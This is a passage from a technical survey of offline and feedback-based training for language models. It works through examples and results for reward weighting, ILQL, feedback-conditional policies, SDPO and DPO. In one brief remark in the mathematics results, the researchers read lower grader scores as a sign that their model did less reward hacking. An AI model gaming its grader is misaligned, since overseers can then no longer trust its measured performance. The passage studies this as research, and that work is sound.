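| Conditioning on a rating of at least 4 | 0.77 | 3.58 |
| Reward weighting on raw ratings, beta = 1 | 0.54 | 3.17 |
| Reward weighting on raw ratings, beta = 0.5 | 0.31 | 2.76 |
| KL-penalised reinforcement learning, beta = 1 | 0.86 | 3.74 |
| KL-penalised reinforcement learning, beta = 0.5 | 0.97 | 3.95 |

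Only the provocative answer gets a 5, so conditioning on a 5 always selects it, which is worse than no training. This is consistent with Brandfonbrener's theorem. If we treat the whole answer as one action and rescale the ratings to run from 0 to 1, $\epsilon$ is 0.3 and $\alpha$ is 0.15. The theorem's upper bound on the shortfall is then 2.6, which excludes nothing because the shortfall can't exceed 1.

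The request succeeds in the narrow sense that the share of 5s doubles from 15% to 30%. Russo proves that exact conditioning on an outcome never makes that outcome less likely. But a high share of 5s does not guarantee a high average rating. A moderate threshold does much better here, and Russo found the same pattern in a simulation with 100 options. One option reliably gave a reward of about 0.9, while the others averaged 0.5 but often gave rewards close to 0 or 1. Raising the threshold improved the average reward up to a point, beyond which the method selected the volatile options.

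Reward weighting has a milder version of the same fault. Each stored copy of an answer gets a weight based on its own rating, so over many copies the odds of plain to provocative become

$$\frac{e^{4/\beta}}{0.3\,e^{5/\beta}+0.7\,e^{1/\beta}}.$$

Reinforcement learning averages the ratings before exponentiating, so its odds against the provocative answer are $e^{(4-2.2)/\beta}$. Reward weighting exponentiates first, which exaggerates the occasional 5. At $\beta = 0.5$, it treats the provocative answer as if it always scored 4.40. Below a $\beta$ of about 0.84 it favours that answer, so stronger optimisation makes the policy worse. A baseline does not change this. Drawing the requested rating from a tilted mixture gave the ideal distribution when every response had a fixed reward, but it has the same fault when ratings are noisy.

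### Labelling with the expected rating

A reward model can remove the fault. If we train it to predict ratings by least squares, its best prediction for each answer is the mean rating, 4 for the plain answer and 2.2 for the provocative one. When we relabel the stored text with these predictions, every copy of an answer gets the same label, whatever its original rating. Conditioning on the highest label now always gives the plain answer. Reward weighting gives it a probability of 0.86 at beta = 1 and 0.97 at beta = 0.5, the same as reinforcement learning. Paster's condition also holds, because the label depends only on the prompt and the answer and carries no information about a particular rater's reaction.

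A reward model trained on comparisons offers less protection. If people prefer whichever answer scores higher in each comparison, the plain one wins 70% of the time, and the Bradley–Terry model gives a reward gap of 0.85 instead of 1.8. If the provocative answer had scored 5 in 60% of cases, its mean would still be lower, at 3.4, but it would win most comparisons and get the higher reward. The Bradley–Terry model converts how often an answer wins into a gap in reward, whether or not people choose as the model assumes.

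Russo describes another solution without a reward model. We rescale each rating to lie between 0 and 1 and label the response "good" with that probability. The plain answer is labelled "good" 75% of the time and the provocative one 30%, so conditioning on "good" raises the plain answer's probability to 0.71 and the mean rating to 3.49. Conditioning always improves the expected rating unless all responses are equally good, but the gain can be tiny. For two options with success rates of 49.5% and 50.5%, one round closes only 1% of the gap to the best policy.

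In *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) give some evidence on training with predicted ratings. They trained small GPT-2 models on 4 million Reddit comments, with a reward of 10 for comments that received positive upvotes and 0 for the others. Filtered fine-tuning scored 7.06 with the actual votes and 7.86 with a classifier's predictions. The same change raised the score of a simple value-based method from 6.23 to 10.0. But the classifier also graded the results, which gave the models trained on its predictions an advantage unrelated to noise in the votes.

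In conversations, luck can also come from the user's replies. A reward model that reads the whole conversation may give a high score because the user happened to be cooperative. To exclude this luck, the model has to predict the final rating from only the text up to the end of the assistant's turn. Li, Nie and colleagues (2023) took a simpler approach for self-driving cars in *Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments*. Their model conditions only on rewards earned before the next highly uncertain moment, and imitates the logged driver without a target return while the uncertainty lasts. The equivalent for a conversation would be to rate each turn on its own, which removes much of the luck but gives no credit to a question that helps two turns later.

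### Combining good parts of different episodes

A log can contain everything needed to learn a good policy even if no single episode shows that policy from start to finish. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct an example with two kinds of episode that pass through the same junction. Episodes that begin at the agent's starting point always take the wrong turn at the junction, and those that take the correct turn all begin elsewhere. A good policy would combine the first half of one kind with the second half of the other. Return conditioning cannot learn this combination because no episode from the agent's starting point has a high return. Value-based methods can, because they learn how good the junction is from every episode that passes through it.

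Once two responses differ by a token, they can never reach exactly the same state again, because the state includes everything written so far. If ratings are reliable and the best response is in the dataset, conditioning on the highest rating finds it, and a value function offers no advantage with unlimited data. Combining parts of different responses requires a network that recognises similar states, such as two proofs that have reached the same equation by different routes.

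A similar problem arises in conversations. Suppose an assistant can answer at once, which satisfies the user half the time, or ask for details first. After asking, it always satisfies the user if it uses the details and never does if it ignores them. The best policy is therefore to ask and use the details. In the log, the assistant asks in half of the conversations, but uses the details in only 30% of the conversations where it asks. Of every 80 successes, 50 come from answering at once and 30 from asking, so a model conditioned on success asks only 37.5% of the time, down from 50% in the log. It does learn to use the details whenever it asks, and succeeds 69% of the time, compared with 40% in the log. A second round of sampling and filtering would raise this to 77%, because the assistant always uses the details it asks for in the new samples, so asking succeeds more often than answering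 at once.

This information can also be added to the labels without new samples. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) proposes working backwards through the logged episodes and relabelling each action with the best return that the log shows is possible after it. In the example, the label for asking becomes 1 in every conversation. Direct answers that happened to satisfy the user are also labelled 1, so a model conditioned on a label of 1 asks two thirds of the time and succeeds in 83% of conversations. Relabelling performs part of a value-based method's computation before supervised training begins, but it does not average out luck.

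Learning from whole successful episodes can also require an enormous amount of data. Brandfonbrener's team give a deterministic example in which only a return above $H/2$ shows which first action is better. Such returns occur in at most one logged episode in $10^{H/2}$, which is one in ten billion for 20 steps. A value-based method needs only data on each individual step. Similarly, if every step of a ten-step solution is right half the time, only about one stored solution in 1,000 is right throughout, and filtering has the same difficulty.

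Their experiments with simulated robots mostly followed the theory. Value-based methods were clearly better at learning to navigate mazes from erratic logs, where an agent has to combine parts of different routes. But with only 25 human demonstrations of manipulating a pen, Decision Transformer did best, and TD3+BC, a simple value-based method, was very unstable. Value-based methods recovered on a pen dataset with 5,000 episodes.

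### Learning values from stored text

Snell and colleagues brought value-based offline learning to language models with implicit language Q-learning (ILQL). One network estimates two quantities. $Q(h,a)$ is the return to expect after adding token $a$ to the text $h$, and $V(h)$ is the value of the text if good tokens follow. Leaving out discounting and some stabilising devices, the loss for each token is

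$$\bigl(R + V(h') - Q(h,a)\bigr)^2 + L_\tau\bigl(Q(h,a)-V(h)\bigr), \qquad L_\tau(u) = |\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)|\,u^2,$$

where $R$ is the reward at that step and $h'$ is the text at the next step, including any reply from the user.

The squared term makes $Q$ an average over lucky and unlucky outcomes. As $\tau$ rises from 0.5 towards 1, the other term, called expectile regression, moves $V$ from the mean value of the actions in the log towards their maximum. For the three responses A, B and C, with $Q$ equal to their rewards of 0, 1 and 2, $V$ is 0.70 at $\tau=0.5$, 1.50 at 0.9 and 1.94 at 0.99. ILQL can therefore assume good later choices without assuming good luck. For the assistant that can ask for details, $V$ after the user replies is close to 1 when $\tau$ is high, so asking has a higher value than answering at once.

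To generate text, ILQL adjusts the probabilities of a model that has gone through ordinary fine-tuning on the log:

$$\pi(a\mid h) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid h)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(h,a)-V(h)}{\beta}\right).$$

This method guides decoding with learned values instead of a classifier. Snell's team also tried using advantage weighting to train a single model to reproduce the adjusted policy. This approach did slightly worse and was much more sensitive to its settings, probably because the weights gave the gradients high variance.

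In their main dialogue test, a model asks questions about a hidden image and loses a point for every turn until another program can identify the image from the conversation. In one version it also loses 2 points whenever the other speaker answers "yes" or "no":

| Method | Best score with the yes/no penalty |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | −10.85 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | −7.48 |
| Decision Transformer | −6.70 |
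| Values fitted to logged returns | −5.91 |
| ILQL | −5.57 |

Without the penalty, ILQL, fitted values and both kinds of fine-tuning scored between −5.07 and −5.25, because the logged questions were already close to optimal. Value learning helped when the reward differed from what the people in the log were trying to do. Even then, most of the gain over filtering came from using values at all, and only 0.34 points came from learning them recursively. ILQL takes about twice as long to train as ordinary fine-tuning, and it uses three networks during training and two during generation.

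### Later methods for conversations and reasoning

Values have not become a standard part of feedback training for language models. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) attributes this to the immense number of possible outputs. That explanation applies better to whole responses than to single tokens, since ILQL can compute a value for every token in the vocabulary at once. Another reason is that online training gets some of the same benefit from new samples. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) trains models through conversations with themselves, using GRPO to give every token in every turn the same advantage, based on the final outcome. This method cannot identify which turn mattered in a single conversation, but the average outcome after a good question rises as the model learns to use the answers.

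Researchers continue to study value-based offline methods for agents and dialogue. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses both ILQL and values fitted directly to logged returns. With the second approach, the assistant in the example above would value asking at 0.3 and answering at 0.5, so it would favour answering, the worse opening. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) estimates values for whole utterances instead of tokens, which leaves far fewer steps between an action and its result, and trains the policy to favour utterances with high values.

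Other methods avoid learning values. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) fine-tunes on logged conversations weighted by their rewards. It claims that Q-learning cannot be applied directly to language models, but ILQL is a counterexample. In one test, the better of its two variants answered 66% of questions correctly, compared with 61% for the earlier method STaR-GATE, with standard errors of about 4 points each. *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (2026) trains code models on stored programs with policy gradients, citing instability in turning learned values into a policy. It argues that the stored data are effectively on-policy because people wrote both the pretraining text and the rated programs. This is a strong assumption, because human authorship does not ensure that a model would write the same programs in the same proportions.

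For reasoning, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* (2024) introduced OREO, which learns a policy and a value function together. It starts from an equation that the optimum of KL-penalised reinforcement learning satisfies at every step:

$$V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t+1}) = r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

Conversely, a policy and value function that satisfy the equation for every state and action must be optimal, so OREO trains both networks to reduce the difference between the equation's two sides. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) is another value-based method for reasoning.

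In the running example, suppose each response is a single action and the value after it is zero. The right-hand side must then equal the value of the prompt. At beta = 1, this side is $0-\log(0.179/0.5)$ for A, $1-\log(0.292/0.3)$ for B and $2-\log(0.529/0.2)$ for C. All three equal 1.03, which is $\log Z$ and the maximum of the RLHF objective.

The equation does not involve the behaviour policy, so a squared-error loss on the mismatch has the reward-tilted distribution as its optimum for any proportions of responses, provided that every response occurs. Reward weighting, by contrast, led to the wrong target on a file with 80% A, 15% B and 5% C. The squared-error loss also averages over noisy ratings, so in the two-answer example it gives the plain answer a probability of 0.86 at beta = 1 and 0.97 at beta = 0.5. A model trained only on stored text can therefore reach the target of reinforcement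 learning, at least with unlimited data and a perfect fit.

The coverage condition is essential. If C is missing from the file, the equation fixes the odds between A and B, but C's probability can take almost any value while the loss stays at zero. Reward weighting would instead push C's probability to zero. With real text, nearly every possible response is missing from the file, and how their probabilities change depends on how the network generalises.

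## Conditioning on written feedback and retraining on new samples

A rating of 3 out of 5 shows that an answer was mediocre, but not why. People more often react in sentences, such as "correct, but far too long". Conditional training can put such a sentence before the answer in place of a control token and keep the same loss. Luo and colleagues give the example of one comment that calls an answer redundant but correct, and another that calls an answer compact but full of typos. Both comments might be converted to a score of 0.8, although they describe different answers.

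Written feedback also changes the problem of return coverage. A token such as "good" recurs thousands of times in a file, while a particular sentence may occur only once, so the model has to learn from similar sentences. Pretraining has already taught it which sentences are similar. Even if no stored answer is both correct and short, the words in the request "correct and short" appear in comments on other answers. Luo's team compare this to image generators, which can draw a banana surfing after training on separate pictures of bananas and surfers. As with an unseen rating, the result depends on how the network generalises.

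### Comments as descriptions and as advice

Chain of Hindsight (Liu et al., 2023) trains a model on answers together with the feedback they received, treating the feedback as a description of the answer. The user later supplies favourable feedback to get a good answer. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) groups this method with Luo's because both treat feedback as a goal.

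Early work on learning from language feedback used comments as advice for revising answers. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, that Scheurer and colleagues (2023) trained only on the revised answers, without the comments. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) kept the comments in the input. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues warn that a model trained to use comments may also follow incorrect ones.

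The two uses conflict when the comment is negative. The model should write a wrong answer if "this is wrong" describes the answer to come, but a better answer if the comment is advice about an earlier attempt.

### The feedback-conditional policy

Luo's feedback-conditional policy uses comments as descriptions. In the offline stage, the reference model answers each prompt, a commenter writes a comment $c$ on the answer $y$, and the model trains to produce the answer from the comment and the prompt. The target is the conditional distribution from Bayes' rule, now with a sentence as the condition:

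$$P(y\mid x,c) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,p(c\mid x,y).$$

In the running example, suppose the commenter writes "correct and clear" about B 20% of the time, about C 60% of the time, and never about A. The target distribution given that comment then assigns probability 1/3 to B and 2/3 to C.

Reinforcement learning would approach this target by minimising $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,P)$, the reverse KL divergence. That requires the value of $p(c\mid x,y)$, the probability that the commenter would write exactly this sentence about this answer. We can ask a person for a comment, but nobody can state the probability of every sentence they might have written. Luo's team therefore minimise the forward divergence, from $P$ to the model, averaged over comments as they occur in the data:

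$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\,D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(P(\cdot\mid x,c)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,c)\bigr) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p(\cdot\mid x,y)}\bigl[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,c)\bigr] + \text{constant}.$$

The right-hand side can be estimated from samples of answers and comments alone, and apart from the constant it is the ordinary language-model loss. Both divergences are smallest at $P$, but a network that cannot fit $P$ exactly will learn a different approximation under each, because the forward divergence penalises low probability on any stored answer, including poor answers that happened to receive praise.

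The online stage repeats four steps:

1. Draw a positive comment from a pool and put it before a prompt.
2. Let the current model answer.
3. Ask the commenter for a new comment on that answer.
4. Train the model on the answer with the new comment in front of it, in place of the one requested.

Luo and colleagues note that the loss in step 4 is a policy gradient in which every advantage is 1. Such an update ordinarily leaves a policy unchanged on average, but here the model can learn because the comment changes between steps 1 and 4. An answer that drew criticism trains the model's behaviour under criticism, so only answers that earned praise train its behaviour under praise.

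In the example, if we always request "correct and clear" and the model fits each round perfectly, the odds of B to C go from 1:2 after the offline stage to 1:6 after one online round and 1:18 after two, because each round multiplies the target by $p(c\mid x,y)$ again. After $t$ online rounds, the target is the optimum of KL-penalised reinforcement learning with reward $\log p(c\mid x,y)$ and $\beta = 1/(t+1)$. The loss has no term that keeps the policy near the reference model, so the number of rounds determines how far the policy moves from it, as in repeated filtering.

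This repeated sharpening can also amplify an incidental quality that attracts praise. When the pool included praise for brevity, answers became shorter during training and the loss became unstable. Luo's team suspect that short answers earned praise for being concise, and that training on that praise shortened them further. After they removed comments about length from the pool, answers grew steadily longer.

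### Results on mathematics

Luo's team started from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model without instruction tuning, and used GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, as the commenter. For each answer it wrote a casual reaction, a more careful review and a score from 0 to 10. The main experiments used the reviews. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and on three tests of general reasoning:

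| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Feedback-conditional policy, offline | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Feedback-conditional policy, offline and online | 38.7% | 47.8% |

The offline model learned to use the comments. On MATH500, it scored 68.5% when the comment was fully positive and 17.1% when the comment called the answer incoherent and incomplete. Before this training, it scored 63.8%. A comment mentioning superfluous code raised the share of answers containing code from 23% to 74%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the developer's instruction-tuned version, scored between 76% and 78% whichever comment its prompt specified. Training on bad answers therefore let Luo's model produce them on request without ruining its answers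 when the comment was positive.

Luo and colleagues used a verifier, conversion to scores and data filtering in their experiments, although they present their method as needing none of these. For the offline data, they sampled eight answers per problem, discarded problems on which all eight were right or all were wrong, and kept one right and one wrong answer from each of the others. The scores determined which comments entered the positive pool. They also gave GPT-5-nano the reference answer when it wrote its comments, so the comments reflected the result of a correctness check.

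GRPO was trained on GPT-5-nano's scores, although in mathematics its reward usually comes from a program that checks the final answer. The experiment is a fair comparison of comments and scores from the same grader, but it does not show that comments match GRPO with a reliable verifier. Late in training, GPT-5-nano gave the feedback-conditional model lower scores than the GRPO model, though their accuracy was similar. Luo's team take this as a sign that the feedback-conditional model did less reward hacking.

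The difference of 0.3 points in mathematics is too small to rank the methods. The feedback-conditional policy led by 5.0 points on AIME 2024 and trailed by 5.8 on AIME 2025, each of which has only 30 problems. The number of updates per batch of samples made a larger difference to its average, which was 35.3% with one update and 38.7% with four. With one update, replacing the reviews with casual reactions lowered the average to 32.8%, still well above the untrained model's.

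Most of the improvement came from the online stage, which contributed 9.9 of the 11.7 points that the full method added in mathematics. The offline stage contributed the other 1.8.

### A model that teaches itself

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the next-token probabilities of another, the teacher. In self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), Hübotter's team use the same language model in both roles and include the feedback only in the teacher's input.

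The student first answers a prompt. The environment returns feedback $f$, such as an error message from running a program. The teacher then reads the prompt, the feedback and an instruction to solve the problem correctly, and computes its probability for every possible next token at each point of the student's answer. It writes nothing new. The loss is

$$L_{\text{SDPO}} = \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\bigr),$$

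and training does not adjust the teacher to reduce it. The gradient is that of a policy-gradient method in which each possible token $v$ has the advantage

$$A_t(v)=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(v\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

If the three responses in the example are single tokens, and the model gives them probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 when conditioned on a comment, their advantages are −1.61, 0 and 1.10. All three tokens get an advantage, whichever one the student sampled, whereas GRPO gives the same advantage to every token of a sampled answer and none to the alternatives. With a fixed teacher, the student would end at exactly those probabilities. Because the target is the model's own distribution given the feedback, any error in how the model interprets the feedback is trained into the student.

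The teacher also needs to change slowly. On a coding benchmark, SDPO reached 36.1% when the teacher was always the current model, and training eventually diverged. It reached 48.8% with the teacher frozen at the start, 49.3% with a slow-moving average of the student, and 50.6% with a mixture of the current and initial teachers.

That benchmark was LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems. In the main comparison, Qwen3-8B rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. However, the team trained and evaluated the models on the same 131 problems, with half of the test cases visible during training, so the result measures how quickly a method solves a given set of problems, not whether the model got better at new ones.

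Hübotter and colleagues also evaluated SDPO on separate test questions in four sciences and in calling software tools. The environment gave only a score on these tasks, so SDPO used a successful answer from the same batch as feedback on failed ones. Across two models and five tasks, SDPO averaged about 70% and GRPO about 67% after five hours of training. SDPO led in seven of the ten comparisons, but more than two thirds of its total advantage came from one of them, chemistry with Olmo3-7B-Instruct, where it scored 80.0% and GRPO scored 56.7%. SDPO trailed on biology with both models and on tool use with Olmo.

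Both the content of the feedback and assigning credit to each token seem to help. In the coding task, SDPO still beat GRPO when the researchers averaged its advantages into one number per answer, and did better with separate advantages for each token. It reached 39.9% with program output as the only feedback, 42.6% with only a correct solution from the same batch, and 48.3% with both. Adding the student's failed attempt to the teacher's input lowered this to 44.5%, because it pulled the teacher towards the same answer. The gain over GRPO was small for the smallest Qwen3 model, and SDPO did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B, which suggests that weak models don't teach themselves well.

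SDPO can also learn before the model has solved a problem, when GRPO's advantages are all zero. On nine very hard programming problems, training with SDPO on each problem separately produced a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for independent sampling and 35.6% for repeated attempts with earlier feedback in the prompt.

### Learning from revisions and predicting comments

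Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, let the model write a second answer. The model makes a first attempt $y_0$, receives a comment and writes a revision $y_1$. Training then raises or lowers the probability of the revision given only the original prompt $x_0$, so that the model can do without the comment later:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(R(y_1)-b_0)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x_0)\bigr].$$

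Here $R$ is the reward and $b_0$ is the average reward of the first attempts in the group. If a quarter of the first attempts succeed and all revisions do, every revision has an advantage of 0.75. GRPO would subtract the average reward of the revisions instead, so every advantage would be zero and the revisions would provide no learning signal.

An exact policy gradient would also multiply each term by the revision's probability without the comment divided by its probability with the comment. This ratio varies enormously over a long answer, and Song's team got better results by omitting it than by keeping it, even with clipping. They liken the resulting method to advantage-weighted regression, but their weights can be negative, so their method can directly lower the probability of a bad revision.

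In Song and colleagues' second method, the model also learns to predict the comment from the prompt and the answer, with the loss $-\log\pi_\theta(c\mid x,y)$ added to reinforcement learning. They argue that this loss improves the network's shared internal representation when successes are rare, because even a failed attempt comes with a comment to learn from, although the loss does not directly favour good answers. When no one else is available to comment, the model can comment on its own answers and revise them. In their tests, the improvement levelled off after a few rounds.

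Song's team trained Llama 3.1 8B with comments from Qwen3-235B, and tested its first answers without comments:

| Test | Before training | GRPO | Learning from revisions | Predicting comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves puzzles | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest-path puzzles | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500, after training on DAPO problems | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
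| LitBench stories, score out of 10 | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

Song's team also ran GRPO with a comment between two attempts and rewards for both attempts. On the two puzzles in the table, the model's first attempts scored 35.2% and 38.4%, no better than with single-attempt GRPO. On a third puzzle, Binary Matrix, they scored 95.0%, against 12.5% with single-attempt GRPO. Showing the model comments therefore did not, on its own, reliably improve its first attempts. Learning from revisions did clearly worse when each comment stated only whether the answer was correct. However, the comments came from a model nearly 30 times as large as the learner, so part of the gain may be knowledge passed from a stronger model. Hübotter's feedback came from running programs and from the student's own successes, so that work is a stricter test of self-improvement.

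Predicting comments is much less useful on its own. Luo's team tried critique fine-tuning, which trains a model only to write the comment, on the same brief reviews they used for their own method, and average accuracy in mathematics fell from 27.0% to 9.1%. The reviews gave general judgements and by design did not say where an answer had gone wrong. The training also included no reward to keep the model producing good answers.

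### Doubts about the self-teacher's signal

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, asked what SDPO's advantages measure. If the model's predictions with and without feedback come from one consistent joint distribution, and the teacher is the current model, the advantages of the tokens in an answer add up to

$$\sum_t A_t(y_t)=\log\frac{p(f\mid x,y)}{p(f\mid x)}.$$

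The sum measures how much more likely the feedback becomes once we know the answer. Apart from a constant, this is the reward for which Luo's policy is optimal. The assumption is plausible when the feedback is a correct solution. It is less plausible for an error message, because the formula would then reward answers that make the error more likely, while the teacher is prompted for a correct solution.

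Shen's team found that this signal rewards stock phrases and import statements as strongly as the choice of algorithm. Their correction, CREDIT, also computes the teacher's probabilities for the same answer after an unrelated prompt, and subtracts a fraction of their logarithm from the advantage. A fraction of 0.05 to 0.1 worked best and larger ones did harm, so removing more of the generic part did not help. On the science and tool tasks, the averages were:

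| Method | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 58.4% | 54.6% |
| SDPO | 66.0% | 63.8% |
| CREDIT | 67.0% | 68.2% |

This supports SDPO's lead over GRPO, but its size depends heavily on the baseline. On biology with Qwen3-8B, SDPO led by 22 points in Shen's runs, where GRPO scored 29.4%, but trailed by 3 points in Hübotter's, where GRPO scored 59.9%. CREDIT's advantage over SDPO is within the margin of error on most individual tasks.

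Another problem is that SDPO compares student and teacher one token at a time. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) shows that this can fail to credit an early choice whose consequences appear only later. In a two-step example, these token-level updates converge to a policy with an expected reward of 1/3, while following the gradient for the whole sequence leads to 2/5.

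The shorter answers that Hübotter's team counted as more efficient reasoning may also be a sign of worse reasoning. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which a confident teacher trains a more confident student, which then becomes the teacher. In its experiments, even a slowly updated teacher shortened answers and lowered performance more than a fixed one. *Rebellious Student* (2026) attributes SDPO's instability in mathematics to the suppression of words such as "wait", which often precede a correction. With Qwen3-8B-Base, SDPO's score fell to zero within 20 steps.

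Written feedback does not always add information. In tests on writing code for graphics processors, *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) reports 26.3% for SDPO with execution feedback and 30.4% with the prompt alone. The averages are uncertain, with standard deviations of about 8 points over three runs, but SDPO scored lower with feedback in every run.

*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (October 2026), a reproduction, is the most serious challenge. It finds that SDPO overfits its training problems, produces less varied solutions and gets worse on held-out problems, while policy-gradient training on the same verifiable reward generalises. The gains in science and tool use did not carry over to other domains. The LiveCodeBench test could not have shown a decline on held-out problems, because it used the same problems for training and validation.

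The reproduction also covers on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), a related method. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) explains that OPSD's teacher is given a reference solution and stays frozen at the initial policy. In mathematics, the solution barely changed the teacher's token probabilities, so the student has little to learn from the teacher. I would treat SDPO as a fast way to improve on a fixed set of tasks, and its broader benefit as unproven.

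### How much reinforcement learning remains

Whether these methods avoid reinforcement learning depends on whether we define it by numerical rewards or by repeated sampling and feedback:

| Method | Samples from the model during training | Numerical reward in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback-conditional policy, offline | No | No |
| Feedback-conditional policy, online | Yes | No |
| SDPO | Yes | No |
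| Both of Song's methods | Yes | Yes |

Luo and colleagues argue that the essence of reinforcement learning is online interaction, not scalar rewards. By that definition, their online stage is reinforcement learning with an ordinary language-model loss. SDPO has no reward term, but its update is a policy gradient. It also relies on a correctness check to choose which answers to show the teacher as solutions. Only Luo's offline stage could run on existing answers and comments without further sampling, and it scored slightly below fine-tuning on only the correct answers.

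## Direct preference optimization and its derivation

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on stored pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one marked. It needs neither a separate reward model nor new samples, yet under ideal conditions it has the same optimum as RLHF. *Direct Preference Optimization*, which introduced the method in 2023, derives the loss from two formulas that RLHF already uses, the Bradley–Terry model of choices and the reward-tilted distribution.

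### From choices to a loss

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma\bigl(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\bigr)$. Zeng and colleagues explain that this formula gives the choice probabilities of a rater who perceives each response's reward plus a random error and picks the response with the larger total. The errors are assumed to be independent and to follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve.

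The second formula gives the optimal policy for a known reward. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward instead, we get

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r(x,y)=\beta\bigl[\log Z(x)+\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\bigr].$$

The normalising sum $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses in a pair and cancels in the difference:

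$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}.$$

Putting this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula expresses people's choices in terms of the optimal policy. The last step replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the model in training. This gives each response an implicit reward,

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\bigl[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\bigr],$$

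and the DPO loss is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded choices under these rewards:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The DPO loss is the loss that RLHF uses to train its reward model, with the implicit reward replacing the output of a separate network. This substitution does not restrict which preferences the loss can fit. *Direct Preference Optimization* proves that for every reward function there is a policy whose implicit reward matches it up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. Such a constant changes neither the preference probabilities nor the optimal policy.

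Each pair requires four log-probabilities, two from the model and two from the reference model. Since the reference model never changes, we can compute its log-probabilities once, before training.

### The two worked examples

In the running example, the rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2, and the reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With unlimited comparisons, the choice rates determine the gaps between rewards, and the gaps determine how far the odds move. At beta = 1:

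| Pair | Rate at which people choose the first | Implied reward gap | Reference odds | Odds after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and A | 0.731 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.63 |
| C and B | 0.731 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.81 |
| C and A | 0.881 | 2 | 0.40 | 2.96 |

The only probabilities that have these odds and sum to 1 are 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. DPO has thus reached the reward-tilted distribution using only stored choices. The implicit rewards are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, which are the true rewards minus $\log Z$.

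DPO also does fairly well on the noisy-ratings example, in which the plain answer wins 70% of comparisons with the provocative one. Starting from a reference probability of 0.5, DPO raises the plain answer's probability to 0.70 at beta = 1 and 0.84 at beta = 0.5. For the same values of beta, reinforcement learning on the true mean ratings gives 0.86 and 0.97, while weighting by raw ratings gives 0.54 and 0.31.

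The gap between DPO and reinforcement learning here comes from the data. RLHF with a reward model trained on the same comparisons would have the same targets, 0.70 and 0.84. If the provocative answer won 60% of comparisons despite its lower mean rating, both methods would reduce the plain answer's probability to 0.40 at beta = 1.

### The gradient

The gradient of the loss is

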